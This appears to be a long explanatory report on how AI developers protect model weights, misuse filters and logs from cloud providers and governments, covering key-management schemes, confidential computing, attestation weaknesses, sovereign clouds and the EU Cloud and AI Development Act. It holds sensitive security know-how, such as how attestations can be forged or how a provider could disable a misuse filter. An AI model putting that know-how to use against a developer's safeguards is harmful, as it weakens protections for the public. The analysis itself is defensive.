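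The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations are much stricter about insiders. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not mention the cloud provider's chief executive. A cloud provider might count as a contractor, although the controls Anthropic describes, such as an internal usage policy, seem designed for people who work at the developer.

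Another recommendation might exclude cloud providers from the threats that developers guard against. Anthropic writes that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Such a regime could well include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since all three develop AI. Excluding them as threats would be reasonable if the regime had inspectors who could detect a theft, but the laws passed so far fall well short of that.

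Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months on the threats it considers and its defences against them. It may redact details about the organisations it works with, so the public version can leave out how it protects weights in a provider's data centre. Outside reviewers would see nearly everything, but Anthropic only has to use them in limited circumstances. The policy also requires a designated officer to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. This rule may be more useful here, because the officer could ask about a provider's access before Anthropic signs.

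In December 2025, shortly before California's advanced AI law, SB 53, took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for meeting its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says the framework covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The announcement of the framework does not mention the companies that host the weights.

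### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels that can be used to judge these promises. Each level is based on the attackers that a developer should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
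| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

A cloud provider is hard to place on this scale because the levels rise mainly with an attacker's money, skill and time, while a provider's advantage is that it already has the building, the machines and the network. One of its technicians acting alone resembles the insiders at level 3. A provider whose executives or government support an attack has resources closer to level 4 or 5. A developer could therefore reach level 3 against every outsider but not against its own provider.

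Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves out the insiders with the most access, so it is not equivalent to RAND's level 3. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the 2026 rewrite also changed protection at RAND's level 4, meant to stop theft by state-level attackers, from a future commitment by Anthropic to only a recommendation to the industry. They add that Anthropic has not lowered its existing protections. They also report Karnofsky's argument that standards as high as level 5 are not currently possible. If he is right, no developer can honestly promise to withstand a provider working closely with a powerful state.

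### Other developers' policies

Habryka could test Anthropic's policy because it made quite specific claims about which attackers the company would withstand. Other developers' policies contain less that a critic can test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-testing group METR, compares twelve companies' policies as they stood before Anthropic rewrote its own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind are among the twelve, but they wrote their policies as developers protecting their own models, not as providers making promises about their customers' models.

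None of the 2025 versions of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Microsoft's and Meta's policies appears to name a cloud provider's staff, executives or government as an adversary. OpenAI requires stronger security controls as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. Google DeepMind recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each dangerous capability. Microsoft aims to protect high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and from insiders. Meta restricts its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and promises protection against hacking as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

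This omission matters most for OpenAI, which relies on outside providers as Anthropic does. Google DeepMind belongs to the same parent company as its provider, so it has little reason to fear that Google will steal its models. But a government that pressured Google would reach the developer and the provider at once, and no second company could object. The same is true of Microsoft, which also hosts its own models. Meta runs many of its own data centres, which leaves it more exposed to its own staff and to governments than to a provider.

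These policies cover governments mainly as hackers, if at all. RAND's upper security levels and Anthropic's recommendations both concern state-backed attackers. But a provider that copies a developer's weights for a government under a valid warrant is not stealing them, so the developer can meet every promise about theft while the government obtains its weights.

### Altered and disabled safeguards

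The policies also focus on one of a provider's three powers, the power to read. METR describes what they have in common on model weights as security measures to prevent unauthorised people from accessing the weights. The policies cover misuse filters separately, as part of deployment, where the expected attacker is a user with a cleverly worded prompt. A provider that switches off the filter fits neither case, because it is not stealing weights or prompting the model.

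Anthropic has partly addressed alteration. In 2025 it reported that it used consistent filters and access rules in all environments, including its partners', although monitoring after the event differed in some technical details. Its requirement that partners check for tampering should also help. The 2026 policy goes further and recommends that developers guard against "unauthorized modification of models". This matters because someone could retrain a model to answer dangerous requests without taking it out of the data centre.

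However, a provider could change something around the weights without altering them, such as the filter's settings or the rule about who may copy the file. Anthropic's recommendation does not clearly cover this, because the model would be unmodified. The policies also do not treat the withdrawal of computing as an attack. They would not have helped in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its own models.

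One reason to put theft first is that it can't be undone, whereas a developer can repair a filter once it knows someone has changed it. But if the provider also controls the log, the developer may not find out about the change for months.

Developers could make their policies much clearer with little effort. Each could state whether it claims to withstand reading, alteration and shutdown, with separate answers for the provider's technicians, the provider's executives and a government acting through the provider. Many of the honest answers would be no, but customers and regulators would then know which protections they had to find elsewhere.

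## Can encryption or hardware isolation keep the provider out?

Encryption can keep a provider from reading stored model weights, as long as the provider can't use the key without the developer's involvement. It can't protect the weights while the model is running, which is what confidential computing is meant to do. Good confidential-computing hardware would keep most of a provider's staff from reading the weights. It offers less protection against the provider as a company, which controls the building and sometimes designs the chips, and it doesn't stop anyone from switching the machines off.

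### Three ways to hold a key

Cloud services usually encrypt a large file in two stages, which AWS calls envelope encryption. The storage service encrypts the file with a data key, has the key service encrypt that data key with a root key, and keeps the encrypted data key next to the file. The root key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request but never releases it in readable form.

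A thief therefore doesn't need to steal the root key, because getting the module to decrypt one data key is enough. Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) likewise say in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on serving AI models securely, that access depends on permission to use the key, not on knowing it.

When the provider holds the key, a server that is starting up requests the weights from the storage service, which sends the encrypted data key to the key service. The key service decrypts the data key, the storage service uses it to decrypt the weights, and the server receives a readable copy. The provider operates every service in this chain, so as a company it could start the same chain itself.

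With a customer-managed key, the developer writes a policy listing who may use the key, and the key service checks the policy before each decryption and logs the result. The developer can also disable the key. These controls help the developer restrict its own staff, but the provider's software enforces them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, since it can reach the key service over the network and in the data centre. An intruder who took over one of the developer's administrator accounts could also decrypt the weights after a small edit to the policy.

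With an external key, the developer keeps the root key on a device it runs outside the provider's data centres. When the storage service needs the data key, Amazon's key service forwards the request to a proxy, which is software that the developer also runs. The request identifies the account making it and the key requested, so the developer can apply its own rules and keep its own log. If the proxy accepts the request, the device decrypts the data key and sends it back.

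Amazon also adds an inner layer of encryption, according to AWS's *External key stores*. The storage service keeps the data key encrypted first with Amazon's key and then with the developer's. The developer's device has to remove the outer layer before Amazon can remove the inner one, so neither can decrypt the data key alone.

Because of the inner layer, the developer can't decrypt the file outside AWS, even with its own key. It therefore needs a second copy of the weights, encrypted some other way and kept elsewhere, in case Amazon closes the account.

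| Scheme | Where the root key sits | Who can cause a decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held key | Provider's key service | The provider, or anyone its permissions system accepts |
| Customer-managed key | Provider's key service, under the developer's policy | Anyone the policy allows, anyone who can edit the policy, and the provider if it bypasses the policy |
| Customer-managed key with Google's Key Access Justifications | Google's key service, under a policy that also lists acceptable reasons | As above, but Google's systems must attach a reason that the policy accepts |
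| External key | A device the developer controls | The provider, but only if the developer's device agrees |

Amazon advises most customers against external keys. If the developer's device fails, or takes longer than about 250 milliseconds to answer, the developer can't start machines or open stored files. One Amazon product manager called this "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path." Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping customers on its standard service, but the risk of outages is real, and most businesses would probably lose more from outages than they would gain from secrecy. But a leading AI developer can afford several devices in different places, and it has far more to lose if someone copies its weights.

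### The reason attached to each request

Google sells a feature called Key Access Justifications that gives a reason every time its systems use an enrolled key. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* explains that most uses come from automated systems doing what the customer asked, but staff may also need a key to make backups, answer a support request, repair corrupted data, or investigate fraud and abuse. The customer can set a policy that accepts some reasons and refuses others.

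Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists a code for third-party data requests, a category that includes legal demands. A developer could refuse that code and still let its servers start normally, but Customer Lockbox gives developers no comparable choice.

Another group of codes marks requests that look ordinary but may not be genuine. Google Cloud uses them if a Google administrator has reset the customer's root-access account, or if Google has used emergency access in the same project or folder within the past seven days. Someone who had just taken over the account could make requests that looked like the customer's own, but the developer would see the altered code and know to check.

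The weakness is that Google's own systems generate the reason. If the key is in Google's key service, Google also enforces the policy and records in its audit log whether it did so. For some of Google's sovereign cloud packages, an outside company's key manager can enforce the policy instead, which makes a refusal much harder to override. Even then, the key manager can't verify that the reason is true. To send a false one, Google would have to build it into its systems, which would take the cooperation of several engineers and look very bad in court. That is a meaningful deterrent, though perhaps not for a company acting under a secret order.

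The feature also has gaps. Customers can use it only within Assured Workloads, Google's product for regulated data. Google exempts some virtual machine and disk features when customers use customer-managed keys, and it makes no guarantees about the reasons given by services that don't fully support the feature.

### After the key is released

None of these schemes protects the weights once a server has loaded them. Google Cloud says its feature controls only the transition from data at rest to data in use.

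A server that runs a model normally loads the weights once, at startup, and may then keep a readable copy in memory for weeks while it answers requests. The developer's external device would log only the key request at startup, so the log would not show whether someone later copied the weights from memory.

Withdrawing the key wouldn't retrieve the weights either. Amazon calls the external proxy a kill switch because turning it off blocks every new decryption. But services that already hold a data key keep working until the customer deactivates the resource or their copy expires. Amazon's main storage service may keep a data key for a few minutes, and a disk attached to a running machine can stay readable for much longer.

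The developer also has to approve routine key requests if it wants its model to run. A provider that could imitate a normal machine startup would therefore receive the key even from a careful developer, because the request would come from the right account and give an acceptable reason. The developer needs a way to know what kind of machine is requesting the key and what software it is running.

In theory, homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it still too immature for the size and speed of modern AI models, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere.

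### How confidential computing releases a key

Confidential computing creates a protected area on a machine, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine. The design assumes an attacker controls everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, as well as the network. The provider can deliver encrypted data to the enclave and carry its messages, but shouldn't be able to look inside.

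Here is how a server would load the weights:

1. The provider's software starts the enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and turns off the debugging tools that would normally let an administrator watch a program run.
2. The hardware measures the software as it loads. It runs each piece through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint and gives a completely different result if a single character changes.
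3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The private one never leaves it.
4. The hardware signs an attestation, a document that contains the measurement and the enclave's new public key. It signs with a key that traces back to the company that made it.
5. An outside verifier, ideally run by the developer, checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
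6. If they match, the developer's key service encrypts the data key so that only the enclave's private key can open it, and sends it back. The enclave then decrypts the weights.

The measurement in the second step is a running hash. If *m* is the current value and *c* is the next piece of software, the new value is H(*m* ‖ H(*c*)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each value depends on all the software loaded so far and the order it loaded in, so malicious software that loads early can't erase its own trace later.

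The new public key matters because the provider carries all the messages between the enclave and the key service, and could copy the data key if the key service sent it back unencrypted. The attestation ties the public key to the measured software, so the provider can't substitute its own public key without invalidating the signature.

In September 2025, Amazon introduced a form of attestation for its rented machines, including those with AI chips. According to AWS (2025), customers could previously set up a machine that even their own administrators couldn't enter, but they couldn't verify that a particular machine was set up that way. A customer now builds a disk image with a reference measurement and adds that measurement to the policy for its encryption key. Amazon's key service rejects a request under that policy if the machine's attestation doesn't match the measurement.

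Customers can also combine attested machines with external keys. Thales, a French company that makes key-management equipment, lets customers limit an external key to particular Google confidential virtual machines, according to its *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*. The policy can specify the project, zone and machine. Google assigns zones and hosts the machines, so a measurement of the software is better evidence than these labels.

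### Extending the protection to AI chips

Models run mostly on GPUs or similar chips, called accelerators, which are physically separate from the main processor. An enclave on the processor alone would protect the weights only until it passed them to the accelerator, where they would be exposed while the model ran.

Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 GPU, can create their own enclave. The accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them in its private memory, encrypts the results before sending them out and issues its own attestation. In the tightest design, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the main processor passes along data it can't decrypt. In a looser design, the processor decrypts the weights in its own enclave and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the developer has to trust both.

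If an accelerator lacks these features, engineers can attach it to the processor's enclave and block everything else on the machine from reaching it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. The approach also needs other protections on the accelerator, such as disabled debugging.

The largest models need many accelerators connected by fast links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and do not cover the security of those links in their paper. That is a reasonable simplification for a design document, but a real deployment would have to protect the links too, because they carry parts of the model's calculations and sometimes its weights.

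### A design for serving a model

The paper sets out principles for a complete service and doesn't describe the machines that run Claude. Its design centres on a small program that runs in the enclave, loads any model and answers requests. The program contains no secrets, so the model's owner, the cloud provider and users can read its source code and check that it doesn't leak anything.

Reading the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it could slip something in. The paper's best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program. The developer can then compile it independently and compare the result with what the enclave runs. Without this check, a matching measurement shows only that the machine is running a particular file, whose contents the developer may have misunderstood.

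How much the design protects against the provider depends on where the key service runs. The provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, and it has attestation checks built in. But if the provider can use it to decrypt the weights, the enclave no longer keeps the provider out. The developer can avoid this risk by running the key service on a machine it controls, but it must then secure an internet connection and write attestation checks that are easy to get wrong.

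A third possibility is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. According to the paper's interpretation, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is awkward with some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage, so the key is lost when the machine stops.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until a server needs to load the weights. A thief with a stolen password could then use it only during brief periods. This suits a model with a few approved users better than a popular chatbot whose servers start and stop all day.

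The design can hide users' prompts as well as weights. A user's device checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can open it. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that the same protections would shield prompts from subpoenas and weights from theft. It predicts, with about 70 percent confidence, that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such services by mid-2027.

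Hiding prompts makes it harder to watch for misuse. If nobody outside the enclave can read a conversation, the misuse filter has to run inside the enclave, and the developer has to decide in advance what the enclave may report. A log of every prompt would break the promise of privacy. Logging only flagged prompts might protect privacy and still allow monitoring, but it would miss any misuse the filter didn't recognise at the time.

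### Apple's public log of software

Apple already runs a large service along these lines called Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers use Apple's own chips. Apple says that even its staff can't see users' requests, that the servers keep nothing after answering, and that the system has no remote login that would let an administrator bypass these protections.

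Apple publishes the measurement of every software version it puts into service in a public log designed to let anyone detect a deleted or altered entry. It also lets researchers download the software to study it. Before sending a request, an iPhone checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurement appears in the log. To run a version that copied users' requests, Apple would have to publish that version first or defeat its own hardware.

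A log like this would help an AI developer whose government or provider wanted a safeguard changed in secret. If the developer put its misuse filter in the measured software, and its customers' systems refused any version missing from a public log, a weakened filter would at least leave a public entry. Outsiders would know that something had changed, but they would need to examine the filter to know whether the change was harmful. Publishing the whole filter might help people get around it, so the developer could instead give the code to a few independent reviewers.

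Apple designs the chips, assembles the servers and writes the software, so users still have to trust that it hasn't built servers with a second way of signing attestations that allows false ones. The log can't reveal a chip built this way, but Apple has tried to reduce the risk by having an unaffiliated observer monitor the checks on servers before they enter service.

### Amazon's Nitro System and its review

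Amazon's Nitro System protects customers' data more by leaving out the tools its staff would need to read it than by encrypting memory. AWS promises in its service terms that its staff have no technical means to read or modify a customer's content on a Nitro machine, so it could be sued if that claim is false. Nitro's published design also covers accelerators, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026).

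NCC Group examined seven of Amazon's claims about its Nitro System and judged that the design fully supported all of them (Redford and Kuan, 2023, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, French edition). The reviewers found that the design has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. Staff receive short-lived digital passes for particular tasks, and quotas limit how many machines they can affect. According to the review, a malicious employee could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

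NCC Group's reviewers relied on interviews with several senior engineers, including the lead engineer, and on design documents that Amazon kept on its own systems. They did no hands-on testing and didn't examine the code in depth. The review didn't cover Amazon's hypervisor, firmware or Nitro cards, or the physical security of its data centres. Redford and Kuan write that NCC Group can't vouch for the accuracy of what it was told, or for whether Amazon built the system as designed.

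They also give no assurance about later changes, whether Amazon chooses to make them or someone compels it to, so they don't address the concern of a developer worried about government pressure.

Amazon has since produced stronger evidence about one component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which is the part of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart. Amazon released it in 2026 with a computer-checked mathematical proof, 330,000 lines long, that the code meets its specification. Unlike testing, which can cover only some of the situations a program may meet, the proof covers all of them within its assumptions.

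Those assumptions include correct hardware and a correct compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof so far covers the operations that create, run and close a virtual machine, and that the engine runs on machines with Amazon's new Graviton5 processor. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proof, which would go well beyond what NCC Group did. Customers would still need evidence that the machines they rent run the proved version, and that evidence would come from Amazon's hardware.

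### When the provider designs the chip

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company whose key signs it. On a Nitro machine, that trust depends on the Nitro Controller, which Amazon makes and which also manages the firmware of the server's other parts, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. If Amazon built a controller that reported an approved measurement regardless of what software was running, the developer's verifier would accept the report.

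The table compares three ways to divide the work.

| Arrangement | Who makes the hardware that signs | Who checks the attestation | Who controls the data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro attestation with Amazon's key service | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon, under the developer's policy |
| Nitro attestation with the developer's own key service | Amazon | Developer | Developer |
| Intel or AMD processor and Nvidia GPU, with the developer's own key service | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | Developer | Developer |

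In the first arrangement, Amazon fills all three roles. This arrangement is a good defence against a hacker or a dishonest employee of the developer, but adds little against Amazon itself. Under the second, Amazon must at least produce a false attestation before it can get the key. Under the third, the provider would need a chipmaker's help, a flaw in the chip or a successful physical attack.

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU, accelerators that the cloud providers designed themselves. A developer on those chips can't use the third arrangement, because no independent chipmaker vouches for the accelerator. A provider can still build an enclave around its own accelerator, as Google did with TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service announced in November 2025 and designed to protect consumers' requests even from Google. But the user still relies on Google's account of the hardware.

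A developer worried mainly about the provider is better off with an independent chipmaker, because the provider would have to corrupt a second company. An independent chipmaker helps less against a government with power over both companies. Having one company design everything does have security advantages, since each additional supplier brings more firmware, more engineers and more places for a hacker to plant something. Amazon could remove the usual administrator tools from Nitro machines only because it controlled the whole design. Intel, AMD and Nvidia could also build compromised chips, and a developer can inspect those no more easily than Amazon's.

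Wilson, an engineer and vice president at Amazon, tells customers that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". The technology can change which company a developer has to trust and reduce how many of that company's employees could do harm, but the developer still has to place some trust in the hardware's maker.

### Physical access

A provider's staff have physical access to the servers, and much of this hardware wasn't built to withstand a skilled attacker with that access. In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used physical access and inexpensive equipment to defeat protections in Intel or AMD processors. In some cases the researchers could also forge attestations, so a compromised machine could pass as a safe one. TEE.fail also affected confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs, because the GPU's protection depends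 partly on the server's processor.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical controls in data centres reduce the risk. These answers are fair for most customers. A bank that rents machines from Microsoft mainly fears remote hackers, and Microsoft's guards and cameras will keep them from physically reaching the server.

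Relying on data-centre guards doesn't help a developer who fears the provider, because the provider employs them. Chipmakers exclude the scenario raised in the dispute over Anthropic's security policy, in which a provider's executives send a team into their own data centre. NCC Group also excluded physical attackers from its review of Nitro, so its report doesn't show that Amazon's hardware would do better.

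The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, has the more modest goal of making an enclave so difficult to read that an attack isn't "economically or logically viable". Whether hardware meets that goal depends on the value of what the enclave holds. A million-dollar attack makes no sense against a shop's customer list, but it could against a leading model's weights, which may have cost a thousand times that to produce. RAND's two highest security levels therefore require an enclave that is protected against physical attack, and the 2025 research shows that such enclaves are hard to find.

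### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies the code a machine is running but doesn't show that the code is safe. If the approved program has a bug that lets a malicious file take it over, the hardware will still measure the program correctly, the verifier will approve it and the attacker will get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program as small as possible, partly because every third-party library could contain such a bug.

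Old versions are a particular danger. If a developer releases a corrected program but forgets to remove the flawed version's measurement from its approved list, an attacker could start the old version, exploit the known flaw and receive the key. The old version would pass attestation because its measurement is genuine and still on the list.

The measurement can also go out of date. Amazon's reflects the machine's state at startup, so later changes don't appear until a restart. Developers have to make sure nobody can log in and alter the software in the meantime.

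Confidential computing also protects a model only at the stages where the developer applies it. Unless training takes place in an enclave too, a readable copy of the weights exists before the developer encrypts them. Anyone who found a forgotten backup of that copy could read the weights despite all the later protection. A thief who takes the encrypted weights can also keep them for years in case the key leaks or better computers break the encryption.

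### The five safeguards again

Even if the provider cannot read a machine's memory, it can still shut down, copy or reconfigure the machine through its control plane. An encryption key held outside the provider's cloud lets the developer shut the machines down, but not keep them running. It can also give the provider another way to cause a shutdown, because blocking the connection to the developer's key service prevents any new server from loading the weights.

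The table scores the five safeguards for a developer that uses external keys, attested enclaves on chips the provider didn't design, and its own verifier. The developer has also moved the misuse filter into the enclave, made the enclave encrypt and sign each log entry, and set its external key service to require two people's approval before releasing a key to any new software version.

| Safeguard | Against reading | Against altering | Against withdrawing |
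|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Strong in storage; moderate in use, because of physical attacks | Strong, since the enclave can reject a changed file | None |
| Misuse filter | Moderate, if the developer encrypts its rules | Strong at startup; weaker if the filter takes settings from outside the enclave | None, but the model stops too |
| Usage log | Moderate, since the enclave encrypts entries before they leave it | Moderate: signatures expose changed entries and numbering exposes gaps, but the provider can still delete them | None |
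| Two-person rule | Not needed, because the rule isn't secret | Strong for key releases; none for permissions left in the provider's account | None for the account's own permissions; the key service keeps working, though the provider can cut its connection |
| Alarm | Not needed | Moderate: the developer's key service can report odd requests, but not copying from memory | Weak: the developer would notice the silence but might not know the cause |

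The safeguards appear much better protected against reading and altering than when all five were ordinary software and settings in one account. Most of the added protection against altering comes from measuring the software, not from encryption, because the developer's key service can refuse keys to a machine whose software has changed. But someone who defeated the chip's protection might read the weights, change the filter and forge log entries all at once, so the hardware is now a common cause of failure for several safeguards.

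In the original account, the provider could switch off the filter and leave the model answering dangerous requests. Putting the filter and the model in the same measured program also prevents this, because removing the filter changes the measurement, so the enclave can't obtain the weights. The provider can still stop the whole enclave and cut off the developer's service, but this stops the model too, so the public isn't exposed to an unfiltered model.

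## Can control be split so that no single provider or government holds it?

A developer can divide control over its systems among several companies, so that no single provider can permanently shut the developer down or use its encryption keys. If those companies are in different countries, an order from one foreign government will reach only some of them. Splitting control protects less against the developer's own government, which can order the developer to use whatever control the developer has kept.

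Adding more parties can protect against misuse or against a shutdown, but a design that protects against one usually makes it harder to protect against the other. Requiring several parties to agree before anything happens makes misuse harder, but it also lets each of them obstruct legitimate work. A shutdown becomes harder if several parties each hold a spare copy, but any of those copies could be stolen.

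### Sovereign clouds

Sovereign clouds are services arranged so that foreign governments have less legal or practical reach into them. Companies sell quite different things under that name, so a buyer should check who staffs the service, who owns it and who writes its software.

Local staff make it harder for a foreign government to act secretly, because the people who would have to copy the data or stop the machines could be prosecuted under local law. Local ownership removes the foreign parent company that a foreign court could order to act. Whoever writes the software can change what every machine does by sending an update, or leave the machines open to hackers by withholding one.

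Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU, and it has its own identity and billing systems. Amazon says the service could keep running if it were cut off from the rest of the world, and that its European staff would have a copy of the source code in such an emergency. The service therefore does well on staffing and is reasonably well prepared for a break in updates. But Amazon owns all of it, so the CLOUD Act probably still applies to its data. The European managers could refuse an instruction that broke European law, which is a useful obstacle, though Amazon can replace them.

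Microsoft sells several versions of its cloud. One uses Data Guardian to supervise remote access to Microsoft's ordinary European data centres. Another runs Microsoft's software in the customer's own building, if necessary with no connection to Microsoft. Local companies also run separate clouds on Microsoft's software: Bleu in France, owned by Orange and Capgemini, and Delos in Germany, owned by SAP. Both have local staff but still depend on Microsoft for software updates.

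France has the best-known ownership rule. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a certificate called SecNumCloud. Since 2022, a provider has had to be based in the EU to qualify, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 percent of it individually and 39 percent together. S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software and is a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, obtained the certificate in December 2025.

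S3NS can inspect Google's updates before installing them. This should catch crude sabotage, but a cloud platform contains so much code that a subtle change could easily go unnoticed. If the US government forbade Google to send updates, S3NS could run the old version for a while, but hackers would gradually find its flaws, and nobody outside Google would be well placed to fix them. A copy of the source code helps only if the local company also has engineers who understand it.

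### The EU's four levels

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 that would turn these distinctions into law. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes it as an attempt to scale up ideas countries have already tried, notably SecNumCloud. The Commission's reasons, given in the explanatory memorandum to its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), are that three non-EU hyperscalers control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market and that EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said she wanted to prevent outsiders from holding a "kill switch" over essential services, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026).

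The Act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The table shows the main requirements in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | Staff | Ownership | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May use support staff outside the EU, with safeguards | Foreign control allowed | State-of-the-art cybersecurity, but no limit on foreign software |
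| 2 | In the EU; EU citizens if the public body requires it | Foreign control allowed, if the provider shows that it prevents foreign access and disruption | Must block remote features in foreign software that could tamper with or disrupt the service, and audit security-relevant code |
| 3 | In the EU, and EU citizens | EU control, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country | As at level 2 |
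| 4 | In the EU, and EU citizens | EU control, with no exceptions | No foreign country or company may have effective control over how the software develops |

According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), almost every provider selling to public bodies would have to reach at least level 1. Governments would then assess which activities need more protection. The Commission assumes only about one percent of workloads need level 4, according to William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The law firm thinks an American provider's realistic route to level 3 is a joint venture such as S3NS.

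Level 2 contains the most difficult compromise. An American-owned provider would have to show that its parent can't make it enforce American sanctions, unless those sanctions are also legitimate under European law. But a US president can forbid American companies to serve a sanctioned customer, so it is hard to see how Amazon or Microsoft could prove this about its own subsidiary. A strict auditor might fail every American-owned provider, while a lenient one might accept internal rules that a direct order from the US government would override.

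In their critique *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and co-author Zuzanna Warso, of the think tank Open Future, expect the lenient result. They argue that level 2 leaves room for American "sovereign cloud" products and that the Act will probably preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70 percent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1.

They also object to the exception at level 3. It would let the Commission approve a country if, among other conditions, the country's laws give it no way to make a provider degrade or disrupt its service. Virkkunen said the CLOUD Act currently makes level 3 very difficult for American companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. But the Commission would decide, and the US government could press it during a trade dispute. Irion and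 Warso want the Commission to consult the public and publish its assessment of each condition.

For an AI developer, the biggest gap in the criteria is hardware, which the European Commission excludes. A service could reach level 4 while running entirely on chips designed by Nvidia, even though trust in an attestation depends on the chipmaker's signing key. Including hardware would be impractical because Europe has no equivalent chips to buy, so no service could meet a strict rule at level 4. Still, a level 4 certificate would be much better evidence about a provider's software and owners than about its hardware.

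The audit rules are better than those behind some existing certificates. Providers would assess themselves at level 1 but would need an outside audit for the higher levels and a review every year. An auditor could not have advised the provider on the same matters in the previous 12 months. This would rule out the sort of double role Kratos had with Microsoft in the United States, though the provider would still pay for the audit.

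The Act would govern what public bodies buy, so it would not require an AI developer to use any particular cloud. But the Commission would publish a list of the services recognised at each level, which a developer could use to choose a provider. The disadvantage is that companies with 15 percent of the market are unlikely to have enough chips for a leading model, and many European providers are much smaller than that figure suggests.

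The Act is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision (European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*). Members of Parliament backed its aims on 11 November (Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). The telecoms association Connect Europe welcomed Parliament's draft report but urged caution about extending the mandatory rules to private companies that run critical services (Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*). Several European groups support the proposal, while other organisations, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory (European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026).

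### Several providers

A developer can also rent from more than one provider, as Anthropic does. Kahn reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus discloses commitments to spend at least $475 billion on future cloud computing, of which at least $389.9 billion goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Agreements to lease chips could bring the total to $750 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. At that rate, the cloud commitments equal more than 14 years of revenue, though its revenue is growing very quickly.

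Four large suppliers are better than one, but about 82 percent of the committed money goes to them. If Anthropic came to distrust one provider, it could move its models elsewhere, but it would probably have to pay for both sets of computers because of its minimum commitments.

Anthropic has limited its partners' power as shareholders more successfully than their power as suppliers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held primarily by "strategic business partners". A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. A partner with such shares therefore can't vote out management over a safeguard it dislikes, but it can still refuse to renew a contract.

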